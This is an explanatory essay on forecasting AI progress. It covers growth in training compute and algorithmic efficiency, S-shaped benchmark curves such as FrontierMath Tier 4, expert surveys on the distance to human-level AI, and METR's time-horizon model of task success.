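Until around 2012, the compute used to train neural networks grew mostly because chips got cheaper, so the cost of training one stayed fairly stable. Since then, it has grown mostly because developers have used more machines for longer. Training AlexNet in 2012 took two graphics processors five or six days, while training a leading image classifier of 2020 took 2,048 specialised processor cores eleven days.

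Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. The cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying these rates (3.5 × 1.49) gives 5.2, close to the growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, more than three quarters of that growth comes from higher spending and the rest from better performance per dollar.

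### How fast algorithms are becoming more efficient

Researchers also find ways to reach the same performance with less compute. They usually measure this progress by how much the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, collects the main estimates. Ho's earlier work with colleagues found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 a year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about a factor of 4 a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and another study's estimate of about 3.

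Estimates from newer data tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central figure of 6× a year, with a range from 1× to 50×, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16× to 60×. Ho's best guess in February 2026 was 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2× and 50×. Five years of progress would cut the compute requirement 32-fold at 2× a year and more than 300-million-fold at 50×.

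Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figure measures catching up, because it tracks the least training compute yet used to reach a level of capability that other models may have reached long before. Later developers can use shortcuts that the first developer couldn't, such as distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. But that 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, whose outputs DistilBERT was trained on.

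The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the chosen level of performance. Ho points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that in image recognition, the time it takes for the compute requirement to halve can differ tenfold depending on the level of accuracy. One can also compare old and new algorithms in two ways, by asking how much extra compute the algorithms of 2020 would need to match a model from 2024, or how little the algorithms of 2024 would need to match a model from 2020. These questions can have different answers, though people often treat them as the same.

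With so few models, chance can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that were a monthly trend, efficiency would improve about 240 million times (5^12) a year. Differences between the companies are a likelier explanation. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that, among smaller models, some developers are up to 61 times more efficient with compute than others. Many estimates assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Ho accepts a critic's argument that correcting this assumption could make his earlier estimate of the growth rate as much as nine times lower.

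*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows that estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on the assumed benefit of extra compute. It estimates that benefit from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and credits any improvement that compute doesn't explain to better algorithms. The Llama 2 models gained a lot from extra compute, which leaves less improvement to credit to algorithms, so using them gives a 4-fold yearly improvement in algorithms. The Llama 3.1 models gained less from extra compute, and using them gives a 20-fold yearly improvement.

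### Why the gain depends on scale

Most of these estimates also assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute for a small model as for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without various innovations. An earlier estimate was that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The innovations they tested accounted for a factor of less than 10, and they judged from other research that the remaining ones would add less than another factor of 10, for a combined gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

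They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

The power law predicts a saving that grows like this if the new method has a larger exponent. Suppose the old method's error is *aC*^(−α) and the new method's is *bC*^(−β), with β greater than α. To match a new model that used compute *C*, the old method needs compute of (*a*/*b*)^(1/α) × *C*^(β/α). The saving is therefore proportional to *C*^(β/α − 1), which rises with *C*. If β is 1.5 times α, using 100 times more compute makes the saving 10 times larger.

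When Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to the compute of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from switching to transformers and better balancing model size with the amount of training data, two changes that matter more at larger scale. A company that invents nothing and trains a bigger transformer every year will therefore show exponential gains in efficiency compared with an LSTM, but none compared with last year's transformer.

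They extrapolated a long way, from experiments that used at most about 10^18 calculations to 10^23. They also did not measure the effect of better training data, which Ho thinks has contributed a large part of the gains. But even a weaker version of their result would mean that growth in compute and efficiency are not separate inputs, and that part of what researchers measure as better algorithms is a delayed effect of larger computers.

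### If money, chips or power run short

One interpretation, which Thompson and his co-authors take in both studies, is that AI has sharply diminishing returns. Each equal step costs several times as much as the one before, so the line will bend once developers cannot pay for the next one. The other interpretation is that the line will stay straight as long as inputs keep growing, as they have for decades, first through cheaper chips and then through larger budgets. Both sides can accept the same equations, but they disagree about how long compute can keep growing and how far better algorithms could replace it.

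Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and compute has been growing fivefold a year. The table shows how fast capability would rise, as a share of its previous rate, if compute growth slowed while efficiency kept improving at the same rate.

| New growth in compute | No efficiency gains | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises tenfold each year |
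|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 57% | 74% | 82% |
| 1.5 times a year | 25% | 56% | 69% |
| None | 0% | 41% | 59% |

The 1.5 row roughly shows what would happen if budgets stopped growing and only the value of chips improved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reaches a similar result for the bottom row, estimating that with fixed training compute, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), compared with the actual 0.55.

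The last two columns are too optimistic if efficiency depends on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* to 200 adds nothing until compute grows too. The paper also suggests a less gloomy possibility, that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing, and might look for other kinds if that growth stopped.

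Several sources of growth seem limited. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that the length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs make little economic sense. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow between a fifth and a third more slowly on a logarithmic scale, depending on the period used for the estimate, unless developers added chips faster.

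The chips themselves may be harder to find. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A leading company's compute can still grow faster than the total if the company takes a larger share. If its compute grew fivefold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, its share would double every year, and a company starting with a tenth of the total would need all of it in just over three years. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects the top companies to capture a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on total production. Speeding up production would be difficult because yearly investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion. Even so, Epoch AI thinks the current trends in compute, cost and power are likely to continue through 2030.

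Recent results partly support both readings. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes 80 to 90% of the differences in performance among the leading models to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold in the paper's data. This suggests that a shortage of compute would slow the leaders considerably. But Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on further training of a smaller model. Training compute has grown fivefold a year on average since 2020, but growth in a single year can be much slower.

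Other inputs were growing during the year in which AI progressed on nearly flat training compute, so that progress is not clear evidence against steeply diminishing returns. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated tasks on which models can practise. Companies publish too little about the compute they use after the initial training for outsiders to estimate its growth. They may have found a cheaper way to improve their models or moved the exponential growth to a part of the budget that outsiders can't see.

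## Distance to the goal

Growing inputs can keep a trend straight for many years, but its shape also depends on how far it is from the goal. That distance may be the gap between a score and the top of its scale, which can be read from a table of results, or the gap between a system and human-level performance, which has to be estimated. Forecasters have extended trend lines across both gaps and made different kinds of errors with each.

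### The S-shaped curve

A score that runs from 0 to 100% can't rise at a constant rate for ever. Suppose that a system's ability, measured as its log-odds of solving a problem on the benchmark, rises by exactly one unit a year:

| Year | Log-odds | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | – |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 7 |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
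| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 |

The score is fairly flat at first, then climbs steeply, then flattens again, although ability improves at the same pace throughout. If log-odds rise by *r* units a year and the score is *s* (as a fraction), the score rises at a yearly rate of

*r* × *s*(1 − *s*).

When *r* is 1, a score of 50% rises at 25 percentage points a year, but a score of 5% or 95% rises at less than 5 points a year.

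A straight line through the first two scores reaches 95% after another twelve years, when the actual wait is five. Two years later, a line through the latest two scores, 27% and 50%, reaches 95% after two years, when the actual wait is three. An exponential curve fits the first three scores quite well, because each is more than twice the last, but it predicts about 60% for the next year and an impossible 140% or so for the year after. Extrapolating a straight line in log-odds avoids all three errors, provided that ability rises steadily on that scale.

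### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI added a fourth tier of problems to FrontierMath in July 2025, after reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) had begun to do well on the first three. Most of the problem writers were mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each spent several weeks on a research project and condensed the result into a question whose answer a computer could check. Epoch AI suggested on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

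The best score rose from about 5% at launch to GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% in fourteen months; both scores are from 量子位. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives GPT-5 Pro's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* gives the next two, and its *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives the score for June 2026.

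| Date | System | Score | Log-odds | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | 5% | −2.9 | Original |
| Later in 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | −1.9 | Original |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | −1.5 | Original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | −0.8 | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 2.0 | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3.7 | Corrected |

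The scores follow the S-shape, with small gains in 2025, a very large gain in the first half of 2026 and a small one at the end. In log-odds, they rose by about 0.3 a month up to January and about 0.6 a month afterwards.

Some of that apparent acceleration comes from the change of problem set. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A correct answer to a faulty problem may earn nothing, so the original scores had a ceiling below 100%. If no system could have earned a point on any of those 19 problems, GPT-5.2 Pro had already solved about half of the other 31 in January, and the pace would have been roughly 0.4 units a month from launch until June. The true figure probably lies between this extreme and the unadjusted figure, since Epoch AI had already repaired two problems by January and a small mistake in a question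 need not change its answer.

The test conditions also changed. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text a model could process per problem by a factor of ten, because models were increasingly reaching the old limit. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro manually through the ChatGPT website because it had technical trouble with the usual set-up.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original set, along with their solutions. This could have given its models an unfair advantage, but there was little sign of one in 2025. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI and three of the 28 that OpenAI could see. This doesn't rule out an advantage for later models.

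We can also use the early scores to test the two ways of extending the line. A straight line through 5% in July 2025 and 31% in January 2026 predicts 61% for early September. A straight line through the same two scores in log-odds predicts 84%. Astra scored 97.6%, which was above both predictions but much closer to the log-odds one. The corrected problems explain part of the gap.

### The ends of the scale

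As on ARC-AGI-3, small differences in the score change the log-odds a lot near the top of the scale. Epoch AI has made two Tier 4 problems public and scores models on the other 41, so Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40. That gives it log-odds of 3.7, which would have been 3.0 if it had solved 39 and infinite if it had solved all 41. In the middle of the scale, solving 21 problems instead of 20 adds only 0.1.

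Scores near the bottom of the scale have the same difficulty. Epoch AI gave xAI's Grok 4 a score of 2% in July 2025 for solving one problem out of 48. It failed on another eight because of network errors. A second correct answer would have raised its log-odds by 0.7.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. 量子位 reports that Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated after Astra solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. This milestone counts all attempts by all models, so it is compatible with Astra missing a problem in its scored run. Jay Pantone, who wrote that last problem, said that earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

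AI can saturate a benchmark and still have much of the subject left to solve. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, by Burnham, introduces Epoch AI's next test, a set of 68 significant problems from Paul Erdős's list that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Astra solved two, or 3%. In the same month, Astra was therefore at the flat top of the curve on one mathematics benchmark and at the flat bottom on another. Someone who looked at either percentage alone might think that progress in mathematics had ended or had hardly begun.

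Researchers tend to replace a benchmark around this point, so the flat top is often short. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, now lists Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, as a "legacy" test. The company's current index includes a version called HLE-Diamond instead, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Most benchmarks still in use will be in the lower and middle parts of the curve, where scores accelerate or rise quickly, and many old ones will have flattened, so we can't infer from either group whether ability is accelerating.

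### How improvements shrink from record to record

In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) found that improvements on AI benchmarks shrank even when measured in log-odds, which suggests that scores near the ceiling flatten not only because of the scale. Because AI benchmarks have short histories, they first modeled records in speedrunning, in which people try to finish a video game as fast as possible. Each of their 25 speedrunning categories had at least 50 records, compared with at most 14 for any AI benchmark in their data. They then fitted a similar model to AI benchmark results up to November 2021.

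In their model, the typical gain from the *n*th record to the next one, measured in log-odds for the benchmarks, is

gain = *A* × *n*^β,

where *A* is the size of the first gain. They estimated β at about −0.57 for AI benchmarks, so the tenth gain is typically about a quarter of the first. For speedruns, where they measured proportional cuts in the record time, β was about −0.93 and the tenth gain about an eighth of the first.

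The horizontal axis here is the number of records, not the date. If records arrive at a steady rate, shrinking gains mean that progress in log-odds slows down. Progress can still be linear in time if records arrive increasingly often. With β = −0.57, doubling the total progress eventually takes about five times as many records, so records would have to arrive considerably more often to keep progress linear.

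Erdil and Sevilla tested the model by hiding the latest improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicting it from the earlier ones. The model's average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement. A model in which gains shrink exponentially did almost as well, with an error of 10.8%, so the data show that gains shrink but not which curve they follow.

If β were below −1, the gains would add up to a finite total and the record would approach a fixed limit. The estimate of −0.57 gives no sign of such a limit. Erdil and Sevilla nevertheless suspect that most benchmarks have some errors that no system can remove, and they expect progress to slow as systems get close to that level of error.

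Individual gains vary widely around the typical size. At any point in a benchmark's history, the top of the model's 95% range for the next gain is about 54 times the bottom. Gains ten times the recent size should happen at most about once in fifty records. If improvements were independent, a benchmark with 13 of them would have up to a 23% chance of at least one such jump. Large late jumps are therefore unusual on any one benchmark but should occur regularly across hundreds of them.

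FrontierMath Tier 4 doesn't fit the typical pattern. The gains between the scores in its table are 1.0, 0.5, 0.7, 2.8 and 1.7 log-odds units, so the last two are the largest. The 2.8 is inflated because it spans a change of problem set and at least one intermediate result, GPT-5.5's score of about 75%. One benchmark can't refute a model that allows so much variation. But the model's data end before most of the progress in general language models, so its estimate of β may not apply to them.

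### Hanson's survey of specialists

No benchmark has "human-level AI" at the top of its scale. In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson, who had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, tried to measure the distance to that goal by asking people. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson describes returning to a conference on probability in AI after 21 years. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Judges found 27% of its sentences true and thought 8% described something important in the video.

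Hanson guessed that in twenty years his old field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance from where it began to human-level ability. Several colleagues with similar experience roughly agreed, and none had noticed any acceleration. The forecast is then a simple division:

total years = years observed / share of the distance covered.

At a constant rate, covering 10% of the distance in twenty years implies 200 years in total, and covering 5% implies 400. Twenty of those years have passed, which leaves 180 to 380. Hanson concluded more loosely that there was probably at least a century to go and perhaps many centuries.

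Over the next five years he put the same question to specialists he met at conferences and talks. He asked them to judge their field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because in hindsight it is easy to define a field around whatever has improved. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* tabulates the answers, which include these:

| Year | Specialist | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Implied total |
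|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 400 years |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 200 years |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | 100 years |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | – |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 2,000 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | 200 years |
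| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Understandable explanations | Under 0.5% | Over 4,000 years |

The division makes the forecast very sensitive to differences between small shares. Two people may say 1% and 5% mostly because they choose round numbers differently, but their forecasts would differ by 1,600 years.

### The same question in a larger survey

AI Impacts asked a similar question in its 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance it had covered since they started. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) compares the results with Hanson's, counting the years left from 2020:

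| Group | Median years left |
|---|---|
| Hanson's specialists | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 |
| At least 20 years in their subfield | 142 |
| At least 10 years in their subfield | 86 |
| Under 10 years in their subfield | 24 |
| Answered about machine learning or deep learning as a whole | 32 |
| Answered about a narrower subfield | 44 |

The figure of 372 years is less precise than it looks. An answer of 5% for 2012 gives exactly that number: 400 years, minus the 20 already observed and the 8 from 2012 to 2020. If the median specialist had said 10%, the result would have been 172.

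The overall figure from the 2016 survey is based on 107 people, compared with about fifteen in Hanson's sample. Only eight of the 107 had been in their subfield for at least twenty years, so the 142 figure is also rough. Experience seems to explain part of the gap between the surveys. AI Impacts suggests that experienced researchers may give longer estimates either because progress has accelerated and their careers include more of the slow years, or because newer researchers overrate the progress they have seen.

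Acceleration would produce this difference even if researchers reported past progress correctly. Suppose a field covered 2% of the distance to its goal between 1996 and 2006 and another 8% between 2006 and 2016. A researcher who arrived in 1996 has seen 10% covered in twenty years, and at that rate the remaining 90% would take 180 more years. One who arrived in 2006 has seen 8 of the remaining 98 points covered in ten years, and at that rate the rest would take only about 112 years.

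In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in their subfield was getting faster. In Hanson's survey, four of the nine people whose answers AI Impacts could classify (44%) reported acceleration, and three of those four dated it to the last two to five years. If the acceleration continued, the simple division would overestimate the time left.

The survey also asked researchers directly when there would be a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. Their median answer was 40 years from 2016, or 2056, the same year that the division gives. This agreement only weakly supports the method, because AI Impacts also asked about timing in other ways and got less consistent answers.

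### Objections to the method

One problem is that nobody has defined the unit of distance, and the choice of unit can change the estimate greatly. A chess program that starts at a beginner's Elo rating of about 800 and gains 50 points a year is halfway to a top human rating of 2,800 after twenty years. Dividing the twenty years by the fraction of the distance covered correctly gives 40 years in total. But distance could also be measured by the program's odds of beating a beginner, which have to grow 100,000-fold. After twenty years they have grown only 316-fold, which is 0.3% of the distance, so the same division gives more than 6,000 years.

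Hanson's question about acceleration partly guards against this. On the odds scale, nearly all the progress in those twenty years comes in the last ten, so anyone who thought in those terms would report sharp acceleration. The first specialists he asked reported none, which suggests that progress towards human level felt steady to them, whatever they meant by distance. This supports the early answers but doesn't make them comparable, since a specialist in robotics and one in language may still have different units in mind. The forecast also assumes that future progress will feel as steady as past progress did.

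A second objection is that extending the trend from the twenty years before 2012 assumes that computing power keeps growing as rapidly as it did then. If the computing power that a researcher can afford doubles every two years, it grows about 1,000-fold in twenty years and about 10^56-fold in 372 years. That much computing power is physically impossible, and it is far more than evolution could have needed to produce human brains. The forecast of 372 years therefore seems to assume that human-level AI requires an absurd amount of computing power. This suggests that progress, as the specialists judged it, would have sped up as systems approached human level, with much of the apparent distance covered near the end.

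The strength of this argument depends on whether computing power limits progress in a field. If researchers lack some essential idea, faster computers may not help them find it, and the wait could be long even if human-level AI needs little computation. Progress could also be slower than the line implies if growth in computing power slows. The objection still applies to the estimate of 36 years, though less strongly, because training compute would grow by a factor of 10^25 in that time at the recent rate of about fivefold a year.

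The method also has to combine the subfields. AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, but notes that a few subfields might be enough for a system that people would call generally intelligent, or that some necessary subfields might not exist yet. If human-level AI needs every human ability, the estimate should use the slowest subfield instead of the median, and Husfeldt's answer on understandable explanations then gives more than 4,000 years. Someone who expects progress in language to carry over to everything else could use Cardie's answer and get 100 years.

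Researchers' 2016 estimates of when AI would reach human-level performance were inconsistent. Reaching it across all of machine learning should take at least as long as reaching it in any one part, but those who answered about the whole field implied a shorter wait than those who answered about a part. Deep learning gives the shorter estimate some support, because this one method spread quickly across subfields that had previously advanced separately.

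### Checking the oldest answers

Mitchell's answer implies that analogical reasoning would reach human level around 2392. One test of this ability is ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that require working out an abstract rule from examples and applying it to a new grid. According to Wikipedia's *Progress in artificial intelligence*, people scored 91% in a 2023 study, while GPT-4 and other models scored 60% on most categories. In 2025 research, the best models scored above 77% and people scored 73%.

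AI seems to have reached the human level on this test more than three centuries early, but only when compared with the later human score. The human score fell by 18 points between the two studies, much more than the models' final lead of about 4 points, so the models in the 2025 study would still be behind the earlier human score. ConceptARC also covers only one kind of analogy problem, and a high score doesn't show that AI makes analogies as well as people do in science or conversation.

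The answers about language look worse in hindsight. Cardie's 20% implies human-level performance around 2093, and Kautz's 10% implies it around 2196. Language models had passed the estimated human scores on SQuAD and GLUE by 2019, and in 2026 Astra solved nearly all the Tier 4 problems, which it had to read and understand first. Neither result covers everything people do with language. Still, if the field had covered 20% of the distance by 2013, progress since then looks much faster than 1% a year.

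Other answers are difficult to check. In 2014, Timothy Meese estimated 5% for early vision and thought progress was slowing. He studies how human vision works, so the image classifier that beat a trained person on ImageNet a year later is not a fair test of his answer. Husfeldt's subfield was explanations that people can understand. Today's models produce fluent explanations, but these may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

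The specialists may have been right about how far their fields had come by 2012, but the assumption that the next decades would resemble the previous two was wrong, at least in language.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

Another way to estimate the distance is to look at tasks where AI has already covered it. AI Impacts dated when programs reached the level of a human beginner and when they passed, or nearly passed, the best people.

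| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional) | About 20 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 (trained person) | 3 |

The time AI takes to cross the human performance range depends on how wide the range is and how fast programs improve. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program rated about 800 existed in 1957, and in 2006 Rybka, rated 2902, passed the highest rating any human had achieved. Programs therefore gained an average of 43 points a year over 49 years. The 1957 rating is uncertain because it comes from a graph with no stated source. Ending the period at Deep Blue's victory in 1997 would shorten it to 40 years, but winning one match doesn't show that Deep Blue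 was the stronger player overall.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set its beginner level at 81% accuracy, the median of five people (the researchers and a few friends). It set the top level at 94.9%, the accuracy of one person who had practised on hundreds of photographs. If we count each correct label as a win against the benchmark, these levels are about 260 Elo points apart, compared with 2,000 or more in chess. Programs also improved about twice as fast on ImageNet as in chess. They crossed the human range in 3 years on ImageNet and 49 in chess mostly because the ImageNet range is narrower, and only partly because progress was faster.

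The range of human skill on ImageNet may be narrow because hardly anyone trains to label photographs. Chess has had centuries of competition and millions of players, so the best players are far better than beginners. If people practised image labelling as seriously, the best might score higher and AI might take longer to get from beginner level to theirs. In Go, the ranks from beginner to top amateur span about 36 steps, and programs that gained roughly one stone a year needed more than thirty years to cover them.

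The dates for the other games are less certain. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) bases its date on a match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw. Chinook never beat him. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases its date on DeepMind's AlphaStar, which beat a strong professional in 2018 but was not clearly better than the best players. How AlphaStar compares with human players also depends on how fast the rules allow a program to issue commands.

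For some tasks, it is hard to date a stage when AI performed at beginner level. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson studied programs that detect this eye disease in photographs of the retina. The first, in 1996, was already close to expert level. It detected 88% of cases, compared with 82% for eye specialists, but correctly cleared only 84% of healthy eyes, compared with 95% for the specialists. Google's program matched a group of specialists in 2016. Johnson gives the interval as about ten years, although these dates are twenty years apart. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that researchers working on other tasks often compare programs only with experts, which also makes a beginner stage hard to date.

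These cases bear on a disagreement about how quickly AI will pass through the human range. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the gap between an ordinary person and a genius is tiny compared with the whole range of possible minds, so AI might cross it quickly. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* replies that in the narrow skills it examined, AI generally took decades to go from poor to excellent human performance. But most of its examples are board games, and ImageNet shows that the crossing can be much faster when the human range is narrow. FrontierMath Tier 4 is hard to classify as a fast or slow crossing because beginners would score zero. A typical problem takes a specialist in the relevant field several hours, and almost anyone else would be unable to start.

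## How success falls with task difficulty

A skilled programmer needs about eight hours to make a tool for testing trading strategies run much faster, but only about three seconds to pick out the shell script from a list of four files. The time a skilled person needs is a rough measure of difficulty that allows such different tasks to be compared. Researchers can order many tasks by this time and see how quickly an AI system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The steepness of that fall strongly affects how fast progress appears to be.

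### METR's model

The best-known version of this method comes from METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems can work on their own. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave AI systems 170 tasks and fitted a curve to each system's results:

chance of success = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)),

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the system's 50% time horizon, β is the slope and σ is the standard logistic curve. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Every doubling of *t* lowers the log-odds of success by β. The average slope in this data is roughly 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. At that slope, a system with a one-hour horizon succeeds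 on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

The formula resembles item response theory, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans instead of on AI systems' results, and fits a slope for each system instead of each task. METR can therefore calculate one system's horizon without any other system's results.

### How METR timed and scored the tasks

The tasks came from three collections. The shortest were 66 single steps in software work that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing a file. Another 97 came from HCAST, a set of programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. One of these, fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, takes nine minutes. The last seven were machine learning research tasks, which METR counted as taking eight hours each.

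Contractors with about five years' experience on average did most of the HCAST tasks in the same computing environment as the AI systems. METR's staff did the very short tasks, using an app that recorded their times more precisely. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. For the others in the first two collections, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. According to METR, using ordinary averages would increase the measured task lengths by about 25%.

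Counting only successful attempts tends to make long tasks look shorter than they are. If someone gives up after six hours, the task is probably long, but their time isn't counted. Kwa and colleagues fitted the same curve to the contractors' results and got a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although contractors could be paid for up to eight hours on a task. The researchers think this is artificially low because the payment scheme rewarded contractors for giving up early and moving on.

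Each AI system tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a finer scale, the researchers set a pass mark based on human performance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour under pass-or-fail scoring, but nearly two hours when they used the finer scores.

The 50% in the definition is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate on a single task near its horizon can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. How hard a task is for AI therefore depends on much besides its length.

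The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's software as the people who maintained it. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes, so at a slope of 0.6 the formula gives it an 86% chance of success based on the maintainer's time and 32% based on the contractor's. None of the three models METR tested completed the job in a total of about thirty attempts. Horizons therefore seem to correspond better to the time a newcomer needs than to the time needed by someone who knows the project.

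### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

The model also gives a system's 80% horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, or log-odds of 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/β halvings below the 50% horizon. With a slope β of 0.6, this is 2.3 halvings, which makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

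This ratio depends on the curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's model to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and compares it with simple exponential decay, in which a system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work. This is the *p*^*L* model of multi-step tasks with minutes in place of steps. Under exponential decay, the 50% horizon is only about three times as long as the 80% horizon. Exponential decay also gives lower success rates on long tasks, such as 6% on a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, compared with 23% for METR's curve.

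METR derives the 50% and 80% horizons from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers to fit both short and long tasks. METR acknowledges that doing better on very long tasks can therefore lower a system's 80% horizon, because it makes the curve flatter. Results on longer tasks can also distort the 50% horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It had solved no tasks between two and four hours long, which lowered the curve for shorter tasks too. METR's original data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, so a few results could move the horizon considerably.

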